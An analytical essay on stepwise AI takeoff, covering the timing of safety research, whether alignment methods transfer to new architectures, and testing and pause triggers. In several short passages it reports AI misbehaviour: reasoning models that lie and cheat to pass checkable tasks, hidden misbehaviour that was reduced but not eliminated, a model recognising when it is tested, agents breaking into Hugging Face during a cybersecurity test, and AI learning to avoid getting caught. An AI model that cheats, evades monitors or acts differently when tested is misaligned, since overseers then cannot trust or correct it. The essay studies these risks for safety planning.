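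Tworek then founded Core Automation. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* lists its aims as new learning algorithms, architectures that scale better than transformers, and a laboratory that automates its own research. According to Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026), the company's most distinctive promise is a system that keeps learning from experience after release, but the company had no commercial product as of May 2026.

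Other well-known researchers have made similar moves. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was leaving to start a company focused on models that reason about the real world. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, had raised more than $1 billion for his company, Safe Superintelligence.

These founders have a commercial interest in claiming that established companies are missing something, since investors have little reason to fund a small rival that does the same thing with fewer chips. Established companies have the opposite interest because, as Ruthenis points out, their enormous spending on computing power pays off only if language models keep improving. Tworek's change of mind about reinforcement learning is more persuasive than his company's plans, because it counts against a method he helped to create.

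### How have the 2025 predictions fared?

*A Bear Case* is unusually useful because it makes claims that one can check. The table compares them with the position in December 2026.

| View in March 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve less on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4 | Wrong on Epoch AI's index, where the gains were about 12 and 11 points |
| Longer reasoning probably won't lead to AI "solving" mathematics | Wrong for many of the hardest problems, including the Riemann hypothesis |
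| Software agents break down once a codebase is complex enough | Out of date, since AI has moved a program of about 500,000 lines to another language in under two weeks |
| Game-playing agents get stuck in loops | Mostly out of date, given GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games |
| Reports of AI producing innovations by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong about the results in mathematics, though people still choose many of the problems |
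| Reinforcement learning won't generalise much beyond work that is easy to check | Still plausible, since the clearest acceleration is in programming and mathematics |
| Someone will find a different approach, probably in the 2030s | Too early to judge |

The failure on mathematics matters most, because Ruthenis had said that if AI solved mathematics, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions. Later in 2025, in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, he still thought that automating formal mathematics might have drastic consequences, but argued that language models could do it without being generally intelligent. People can hold only about seven ideas in mind at once, so a hard problem forces them to invent new concepts that compress it. A model can hold far more at once and remembers obscure theorems from every field, so it might solve the same problem by combining what it already knows.

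A 250,000-page proof shows that a model can handle far more detail than a person, but its length is no evidence of whether it contains new concepts. A better test is whether mathematicians find ideas in the AI proofs that they can use elsewhere. If they do, the claim that language models only recombine old material will be much harder to defend.

The software result has a similar limitation. When engineers translate an existing program, they can compare the new version with the old one at every stage. The result shows that complexity alone does not defeat AI agents, but they may still struggle when nobody can easily check their work.

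There is also evidence against his forecast about AI research. He bet that language models wouldn't automate even the kind of research that improves them, but Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. People still supervised that work, so he hasn't lost the bet yet.

The sceptical case is therefore narrower than it was in 2025. It now relies mainly on work without clear answers, such as choosing a research direction or running an organisation for years. A machine would need to be able to do such work to go far beyond people without their guidance.

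### Would a missing paradigm mean a long wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common argument that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does in its own way, and probably deep learning. Critics such as LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong when it turned to language models, so the missing idea might be as large as the transformer, or at most as large as deep learning.

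To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he defends it as the default when people don't understand the underlying process. A simple formula reproduces his numbers:

P(new paradigm within x years) = x ÷ (x + t)

where t is the number of years since the last one. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about five. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter, because the field has many more researchers than before and AI is starting to help them.

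He also expects little delay between discovery and use. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the data centres.

The estimate is sensitive to the starting point. If one counts from the first reasoning models of 2024, the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within two years. It also gives a 25% chance that the next advance as important as the transformer takes more than 27 years. Alexander's numbers are a good argument against dismissing the risk over the next generation, but they are not evidence that AGI is close.

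Ruthenis instead suggests a constant chance of a breakthrough each year, as in the earlier model of randomly timed steps. With the same median of nine years, the 25% point moves only from 3 years to 3.7. The choice of rule matters much more for long waits. Lindy's Law gives a one-in-ten chance of waiting over 81 years, compared with about 30 years under the constant-chance rule.

The number of missing ideas matters more than either rule. If a breakthrough is equally likely to arrive at any time and the median wait is nine years, it has a 32% chance of arriving within five years. If AGI needs two such breakthroughs, and researchers can't start on the second until they have the first, the chance of getting both within five years is 6%.

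Existing data centres might not help as much as Alexander expects, either. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that people learn from far less data than language models do, but that there is no known evidence that brains need fewer adjustable connections for similar performance. A new architecture could therefore learn from little data and still be too big to run cheaply, which would make a large jump on companies' existing chips less likely.

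Alexander also argues that leading companies have little incentive to risk much on alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have "lying around", and then for progress to resume where it left off.

Tworek's account supports only half of this. In a podcast interview reported by The Decoder, he said that the major laboratories are all optimising the same transformer technology, and that rigid teams, high pay and competition for users discourage risky research. If he is right, however, many of the alternatives may be barely developed. Ruthenis thinks that one trick added to current models could work almost at once, whereas a major change of architecture and training would take at least five years to optimise and scale up.

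Alexander's claims about speed are also in some tension. If a new paradigm begins where language models stop and improves at the same rate, takeoff is gradual. But if companies can immediately give it several years' worth of accumulated computing power, its first full-scale version might start well above that point, which would be a step up in capability.

### What would a change look like from outside?

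A real change of architecture should produce effects that scaling up the old design wouldn't. Continual learning is the easiest of these to test for. An evaluator could give a model an unfamiliar job, let it practise for a month, and then delete all its notes and records of earlier conversations. A model with frozen weights would perform as it did at the start, but one capable of continual learning would keep most of its skill.

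A system that replaced the transformer's main mechanism might also slow down much less as its input got longer. This is weaker evidence of a new architecture, because developers can also make transformers process long inputs faster.

A small company matching the leaders with a fraction of their chips would be more striking. Money and scale couldn't explain its success, though training on a stronger model's answers might. Axios notes that the need for computing power, data and patience with losses favours the incumbents, so a start-up with a good design might have to partner with one of them before it could demonstrate much. Meta already planned to work with LeCun's new company.

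A slowdown in current models might be an early warning, but not a reliable one. Alexander expects the serious search for alternatives to begin when progress slows, as do Genewein and colleagues, but Tworek and others began looking while language models were still improving quickly.

Secrecy makes all these signs harder to see. Google published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could build one. Companies now have strong commercial reasons to hide a design that rivals could copy, and they often hide the size of their training runs too. Without that figure, an outsider who sees a sudden improvement can't tell whether it came from a better architecture or a bigger model. For example, outsiders learned from the Riemann proof what an unreleased model could do, but not why it could do it.

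Laboratories can also use a new method long before the public hears of it. OpenAI had a prototype reasoning model at least ten months before it released one. If a company had a prototype of the transformer's successor in December 2026 and waited ten months, the public could first test it in October 2027.

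## When should safety research be done?

In a takeoff that comes in steps, the best time to do safety research depends on whether its results will still hold after the next change of architecture. If most results carry over, researchers should study the strongest systems available and build on what they learn. If few do, much of that work goes out of date at each step, and it makes more sense to train people, set aside money and develop methods that would suit any design.

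### Early work and late work

Toby Ord described the general trade-off in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). His main reason for waiting is that people are "nearsighted" about time. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that others would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

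Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. Someone who notices that a field is heading in the wrong direction does more good by saying so in its first year than in its tenth. Skills last for the rest of a career, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when building up money, trained people and political influence, because these can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter.

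Ord was least sure about "serial depth", the need to do some research in sequence. This could matter a lot if the interval between two steps is short. One rough guess is that a software project's output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, a team of 100 takes six months to do what a team of 10 does in a year. The rule is too pessimistic for problems that need a single idea, because if each team is unlikely to find the idea, ten independent teams have nearly ten times the chance that one team has.

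A reply to Ord came from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He pointed out that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives late, many people will have had time to work on it, but if it arrives early, only those already working can help. He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead ("later"):

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

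Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort the problem will have received by the time people need a solution. He assumes that, for a problem of unknown difficulty, the chance of success grows with the logarithm of total effort, so an extra hour is less valuable when r is larger.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which make work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later case. In a second model, where today's work also attracts more work later, work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. The guesses varied widely, and those for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case was worth orders of magnitude more than the other, and suggested separate efforts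 aimed at each.

Eleven of his 20 years have now passed. The median guess made the early case four or five times less likely than the later one, but the early case now looks much more probable than it did. The same reasoning applies to the next change of architecture. If it comes within a year, only people who are already preparing can help, so an early change deserves more attention than its probability alone suggests.

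### Is time during takeoff worth more?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that the safest path was probably to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff. One argument for this view is that a year during takeoff is more useful for safety than a year before it. Researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Governments tend to regulate in response to events, and by then there would be events to respond to. The public would also have time to get used to AI and build defences against its misuse.

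If that is right, it could be worth giving up some time now to gain time during takeoff. One rough guess is that giving up six months now would add three months during takeoff, so the trade is worthwhile only if the later months are at least twice as valuable. In practice, though, a company can bring AGI forward by working faster, but it has much less control over how fast takeoff goes afterwards.

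The argument also depends on smooth progress, because each generation of AI is supposed to help researchers make the next one safe. A large step could prevent this if the older systems couldn't understand what the new one was doing.

In a stepwise takeoff, the value of a year's research depends on how many steps separate it from the dangerous system. Suppose 30% of what researchers learn still applies after each step. Work done in the last interval before that system keeps all its value, work from the interval before keeps 30%, and work from the one before that keeps 9%. If 80% still applies after each step, the figures are 100%, 80% and 64%. So if little carries over, time during takeoff is especially valuable only near the end, and nobody will know for certain which interval is the last.

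Some funders might respond by saving their money until the danger is obvious. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice, including the possibility of a "fire alarm" showing exactly when AGI will arrive. The funders' plan became 36% more valuable if they had six months' notice and could spend 10% of their money in that time, and 56% more valuable if they had a year's notice and could spend 20%.

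Yet the possibility of an alarm also meant that the funders should spend more beforehand. Cook and Corlouer recommended spending at least 5% of the available money each year, and up to 35% in some cases, compared with at most 3% at the time. They stressed that the results depended on their guesses for the inputs.

They had estimated that the effective altruism movement, which funded much of this research, had about $32 billion behind it. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. The collapse was a better argument against waiting than anything in the model. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field's money and publications up to June 2026, the FTX Future Fund had pledged about $160 million at its launch but had paid out only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants.

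### What carries over to a new architecture?

In 2016, Paul Christiano made an influential case for doing safety research on present methods. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that developers would reach AGI by scaling up known techniques, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Even if they needed a new idea, he expected the resulting system to use many of the same techniques. So he thought studying a concrete system was one of the best ways to make progress, even for people who expected that system to change.

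He also put an upper limit on how much benefit researchers lose by not knowing the final design. Suppose the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one, and safety work on one design is useless for all the others. Researchers who work only on the most likely design still get, on average, a quarter of the benefit they would get if they knew the final design. This holds only if they understand the design well enough to study it, since they can't run experiments on an architecture that nobody has described.

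The field's history so far mostly supports Christiano. In 2017 he and his colleagues trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two clips showed better behaviour. This became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers later used to turn language models into helpful chatbots. The method still worked when researchers moved from game-playing agents to transformers, a much larger change than most. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on RLHF and related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025.

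Interest has faded in "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised agents, whose results were supposed to apply to any architecture. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where this work began, moved from research to communications and policy in 2024. The loss of interest shows that work can be independent of any architecture and still be hard to use on the systems people build, though it doesn't prove that the theory was wrong.

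Steven Byrnes expects a larger change. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that future brain-like AI would bring different alignment problems because its behaviour would come from a different source. A language model learns to continue human text, so it tends to do what people usually write in a given situation, and this includes ordinary decency. As a rough illustration, he supposes that a model's chance of writing a difficult proof is one in 10^50 before training, 0.1% after learning from text, 1% after human feedback and 30% after practice on problems with checkable answers. Almost all the proportional improvement comes from imitation, and human feedback only selects among habits the model already has.

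A brain-like AI would learn from rewards, and all its desires would come from its reward function, the part of its program that scores what happens. If it watched a man queue politely and come away with ice cream, it would learn that queues can lead to ice cream. But it would join one only if it already wanted ice cream, and the man's manners would give it no reason to be polite. Byrnes thinks that rewarding such an AI for behaviour people approve of would probably teach it to avoid getting caught. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* (2026) says that nobody knows what code to write for the reward function.

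He also doubts that weaker, trusted AIs can supervise stronger ones. Suppose an AI has spent six months building a company and learning from everything that happened. A supervisor that checks one in a thousand of its decisions can't judge a decision without knowing that history, so a spot check takes nearly as much work as redoing the whole project.

Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*. He accepted that two architectures could be very different from a safety point of view, but he expected three kinds of method to transfer: human feedback, interpretability (reading what happens inside a model) and control (limiting the damage a model can do even if it is hostile).

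Both may be right about different methods. Control methods should transfer best, because isolating a system, restricting its permissions and recording its actions don't depend much on how it learns. Interpretability tools would need rebuilding for a new internal structure, though some of their underlying ideas might still work. RLHF is the most likely to fail, because its success depends partly on starting from a model that already imitates people.

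### What survived the move to reasoning models?

Reasoning models are the best recent test of transfer. Byrnes thinks the new kind of training made models less trustworthy, because it rewards success on checkable tasks by any means, including cheating. He mentions reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. Developers can reduce the problem by fixing faulty training tasks, but he doesn't know whether they can remove it.

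The measurements are more mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by researchers at Huawei, compared how often attacks succeeded against 32 open models from 13 families. The three safest were all reasoning models, which suggests that reasoning can help a model recognise a harmful request. But OpenAI made two of the three, so its safety training may explain part of the result. The study also found that further training or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers) could weaken a model's safeguards.

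*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) offers a possible explanation for weak transfer. The researchers switched off neurons that models rely on for reasoning and found that the models' safety behaviour was largely independent of those neurons. The models had apparently learned to refuse certain kinds of request without working out why those requests were harmful. If so, better reasoning wouldn't automatically make the old safety training more effective. Training models to explain their refusals step by step made them safer without making them much less useful.

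Developers had begun to build new methods within months. In December 2024, three months after releasing its first reasoning models, OpenAI introduced "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deliberative alignment outperformed earlier methods. Much of the later work the survey covers drops RLHF-style training and simply trains models on examples of safe reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published a related method that reduced hidden misbehaviour about 30-fold but didn't eliminate it.

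The step also created a new weakness and a new opportunity, because the models write out their reasoning. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) describes how attackers can target this reasoning, and how defenders now try to train, steer or monitor it instead of checking only the final answer. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly argued that developers should protect this way of monitoring a model's thinking, because it may not last.

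Interpretability research seems to have survived the shift to reasoning models well. In May 2026, Anthropic published a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. Researchers had used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1% of real conversations. But reasoning models kept the transformer's internal structure, so we can infer little from this about a design that replaces it.

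The broad approaches remained useful, but many of the specific techniques needed changing. OpenAI also had much more time than outsiders, since its prototype existed at least thirteen months before the company introduced deliberative alignment. Nobody has quantified how much of the earlier safety work kept its value.

### An illustrative portfolio

The following numbers are invented, but they show how transfer and timing interact. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year of a new architecture. Work on current systems is worth 100% if people need it before the change and 30% if they need it afterwards. General work, such as training researchers or building secure test facilities, is worth 60% either way. If people need the results in T years, the expected value of work on current systems is

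V(T) = 30% + 70% × 0.75^T

This gives 69% if they need it in two years and 52% if they need it in four. The two kinds of work break even at about three years. If each later change of architecture also destroyed 70% of what was left, the break-even point would fall slightly to 2.7 years.

The table shows the break-even point for other assumptions, with general work always worth 60%. Work on current systems is better if people need the results sooner than the time shown.

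| Yearly chance of a new architecture | 10% of value survives | 30% survives | 50% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 years | 8.0 years | 15.3 years |
| 25% | 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |

If 60% or more survives, work on current systems is never the worse choice, however soon the architecture changes.

A 25% yearly chance is high by historical standards. Scott Alexander's three-year estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* works out to about 9% a year for an advance as important as the transformer. At that rate, the break-even point moves to nearly nine years. The 25% figure makes more sense for smaller steps, such as reasoning models, or if AI greatly speeds up the search for new designs.

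Current research would lose much less value if it became outdated gradually. Cook and Corlouer guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050, a loss of about 4% to 15% a year. For safety research as a whole, they assumed a loss of 3% a year. In the example above, the expected loss in the first year is 17.5%, but the actual loss comes all at once or not at all. A funder could adjust to a gradual loss, but a step may make many specialists' skills outdated at the same time.

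Even if one kind of work is better, not everyone should do it. If both have diminishing returns, with benefits that grow with the logarithm of effort as Cotton-Barratt assumes, each should get a share of the effort proportional to its value. Work on current systems should then get 54% of the effort if people need the results in two years, 46% if in four years and 36% if in ten. The best split changes only moderately between two years and ten, so a field that doesn't know the date can divide its effort roughly in half without losing much.

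### Attention comes in waves

In practice, funding tends to rise after something dramatic rather than follow a plan of this kind. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 427 safety papers in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. The number rose to 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. But the public was reacting to a product, and the change of architecture behind it was already five years old.

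Funding can take longer to arrive. The same dataset lists no separate grants for testing dangerous capabilities before 2024 and about $97 million since then, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. These totals leave out most of what companies spend on their own research. But if grants typically arrive one to three years after the event that prompted them, and the intervals between jumps shrink to less than a year, funders will often pay for research on the previous architecture.

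Interest in safety research can fade between steps. Each year that AI improves without a disaster makes earlier warnings seem exaggerated, even if they didn't predict one that year. Cotton-Barratt noted that it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for an unlikely event, because the work will probably look wasted afterwards. If steps arrive at random, some intervals will be long enough for many researchers to leave and funders to lose patience.

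Promises made during a wave of attention may also be short-lived. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders left, and released its first reasoning models four months after that.

Alarming incidents can bring attention back without a step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that the incident made further warning signs, and useful government responses to them, more plausible. It adds that researchers should consider how their own work affects the chance of such warnings. A safeguard that prevents only minor, visible failures might make people feel safer without reducing the largest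 risk. Researchers therefore have a reason to report near misses, since a failure they catch and publish can also serve as a warning.

### A plan by phase

Before a step, the most valuable work is whatever a new architecture is unlikely to make obsolete: training people, securing test facilities, saving some money and agreeing in advance who gets access to a new system. A smaller group should study specific designs that might come next. For example, *My research agenda and work* (2026) tries to predict how developers might add continual learning and better self-management to language models, and what alignment problems would follow. Researchers can also try current safety methods on existing alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, to estimate early how well the methods transfer.

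This work can't wait until a step looks close, because if steps are randomly timed, researchers are always in the "before" phase. Early preparation matters most if Byrnes is right that people would get little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says safety researchers should prepare for brain-like AI while it can still only run toy demonstrations. He doesn't expect the new AIs to help in time, since by the time they could do useful alignment research, they would find it much easier to build superintelligence. Today's language models might help sooner, and they are already more capable researchers than he expected.

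**Just after a step,** researchers should first repeat their old tests and safety methods on the new design, including small versions of it. This would replace the invented 30% with a measurement. If most methods still work, the field can return quickly to its earlier plans. If most fail, researchers should move to the new design at once, because many discoveries will be easy and the system is probably as weak as it will ever be. Funders could speed this up by keeping a reserve they can spend within weeks, without a new round of applications. Outside researchers need access early enough to take part, which depends on the rules for testing and release.

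**During the interval.** Most technical researchers can now study the current architecture in depth, using its own models to do more of the experiments. They should try to explain why a method works, since an explanation is more likely than a list of successful settings to still apply after the next step. Some people and money, about half under the illustrative numbers, should stay reserved for the general work even when current systems seem well understood. That share should shrink if methods prove to transfer well, and grow if developers start getting good results from a design that works very differently.

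## When should testing and pauses take place?

Many rules for testing AI require tests after a certain amount of training or every few months. This works well only if capability grows smoothly, so that little can change between tests. In a stepwise takeoff, tests and pauses would need to be timed more by changes in design and measured ability than by computing power or the calendar.

### Approximate continuity

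Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this kind of assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability makes no large jumps while the inputs grow gradually. The assumption could still hold if AI sped up research so much that a year's progress took a month.

The plan relies on AI capabilities improving gradually. This lets developers try a safety measure on today's models, see where it fails, and fix it before the failure becomes dangerous. It also means they only have to prepare for what the next several increases in scale could plausibly bring, rather than for arbitrarily powerful AI. For example, a developer can choose a test score at which misuse becomes a serious risk, forecast when a model will reach it, and have safeguards ready by then.

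By its own account, the plan would probably miss some major problem if AI went straight from a 2025 chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete. The illustrative 19-fold step is far smaller. If each increase in scale is tenfold, the step covers about 1.3 of them, so developers who plan three increases ahead have already considered what the new system might do. They would be wrong about the date, and would need safeguards 14 months earlier than expected. A step to a very different kind of system could bring dangers they hadn't considered.

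### Which triggers would a step break?

A threshold based on training compute is the easiest to bypass. Suppose a rule requires tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. After a 19-fold gain in efficiency, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 5 × 10^24 operations and wouldn't have to test it. A regulator could lower the threshold, but only after learning of the gain.

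Calendar rules have a different weakness, because effective compute can grow much more in one interval between tests than in another. In the illustrative model, it grows about 2.3-fold between six-monthly tests if no step occurs, and about 44-fold if one does. Tests at fixed increases in effective compute account for better algorithms, but a single training run could still pass several test points at once. The developer would have to test smaller versions of the new design first, or stop the run partway.

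In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a perplexity limit that they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's score on a logarithmic scale was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative abilities will appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

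Such a limit would catch an architecture that predicts text more efficiently, however little computing power it used. But it would have missed the step to reasoning models. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o, a conventional model, and o1, a reasoning model, have the same score of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who published these figures, warned that a limit on the first stage alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

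Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different test material and split words into different numbers of pieces. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity limit but think other ways of slowing AI are better, partly because developers could game the limit. They point out that a very capable model could avoid using the letter Z. It would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. An architecture that didn't learn by predicting text might have no comparable score.

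### A trigger for changes of design

A trigger tied to design would need a broad definition of architecture. Developers might have to report any major change in the training goal, in when the model can learn, or in how it uses computing power to answer. Most reported changes would bring only small gains, so the rule would also need a minimum predicted gain. Developers could estimate the gain by extrapolating from small versions of the old and new designs, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. If the predicted gain were more than, say, fivefold, they would have to run safety tests on the small versions before going further.

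Extrapolations can be badly wrong, so the rule would also need a backstop based on ability. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one that needs no definition of architecture. It covers a family of models as soon as any version, even a partly trained one, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the required waiting period. The developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, and can then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

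This proposal lets training continue during the wait. If the wait blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate unused. But in a stepwise takeoff, the full-size system may exist before anyone has finished testing a weaker one.

Someone outside the company's management would also have to see the design. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that he also wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Neither rule depends on a forecast of when the next step will arrive.

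### What companies did in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and other safety projects.

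Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei presented this as an experiment and suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first. Because the rule is based on capability, a step would trigger the wait even if the new model used little computing power, though the wait would be the same for a small refinement as for a new architecture.

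OpenAI ties its safeguards to how people use a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and further protection when the public does. OpenAI reviews the model before staff can use it and again before the public can. This works for a capability jump of any size, though the riskiest period may come before the first review, when researchers know least about the new system.

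OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* partly fills that gap. It argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The requirement would cover the kind of training that produced reasoning models, but it might not cover a new architecture that learns in another way.

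In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so commercial pressure would lead companies and auditors to accept weak arguments. Westover compares safety-case-based pacing to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A large step makes this worse, because one training run could take AI from well short of the edge to beyond it.

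### Why might six weeks gain only three days?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland says the true figure is probably slightly higher.

The estimate comes from a model in which AI reaches each milestone at a certain level of effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to find that level for automated coding by measuring how much AI speeds up software engineers and assuming that the extra speed keeps doubling at a steady rate. If engineers worked at twice their normal speed today, the next three doublings would take them to three, five and nine times their normal speed.

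Delaying pretraining doesn't stop research, which is why the loss is so small. When training starts in January, it can use algorithms that researchers improved in the meantime. The lasting loss comes mostly from going without the new model's help for six weeks. A simple formula, much cruder than the group's model, gives a similar figure:

days lost = D × (1 − 1/s)

D is the length of the delay, and s is how many times faster research would go with the new model. If the new model made research 6% faster, a 42-day delay would set research back by 2.4 days.

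| What the delayed run would produce | Time lost from a 42-day delay |
|---|---|
| A refined model that makes research 6% faster | 2.4 days |
| A new architecture that doubles the speed of research | 21 days |
| A new architecture that is itself the dangerous system | 42 days |

The two-to-three-day estimate could therefore be much too low if the delayed model contained a step. There is no public evidence that it did.

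If the next architecture is still undiscovered, the delay might lead researchers to find it sooner. Suppose postponing the run frees enough chips to give them 50% more computing power for experiments. By Cotra's formula, which weights labour and computing power equally, discovery speeds up by 22%, so researchers do 51 days of searching in 42. But moving staff to safety work slows discovery. We can't calculate which effect was larger at Anthropic, because the company hasn't said how it used the chips.

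Waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new model. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Using the same group's takeoff model, Gould and Bostock found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

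That explanation wouldn't hold just after a large step, when the older model might be far behind. Each wait would then gain more time, but no more than its own length unless the lost research also slowed later generations. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which superintelligence is six generations away. Six waits of 14 days would gain at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during them. If each generation doubles the speed of research, the formula gives a gain of 42 days.

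A better rule for a stepwise takeoff would be to wait longer after larger jumps. annawang already expects waits to grow as models become more capable, because some problems, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

### Do pauses build an overhang?

People who want AI to slow down disagree about whether it should stop. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down to gain time, which competition makes hard for any one company or country to do alone. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

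Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argued in an earlier essay that delaying critical capabilities by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

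Critics of pauses argue that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so capability jumps when it ends. The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. The table applies the baseline growth rates to a one-year pause.

| What stops for a year | What builds up | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Years of baseline progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | Data centres and better algorithms | 11.25-fold | 1 |
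| Training runs and research on algorithms | Data centres | 3.75-fold | 0.5 |
| Training runs and growth in data centres | Better algorithms | 3-fold | 0.5 |
| All three | Nothing | None | 0 |

In the first row, the pause gives researchers a year to study existing systems, but the next model is as strong as it would have been without the pause. In practice the jump would probably be smaller, because investors would spend less on data centres that nobody could use for training. Supporters of a pause say a sudden surge at the end would mean the pause had failed. Regulators could reduce the risk by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs.

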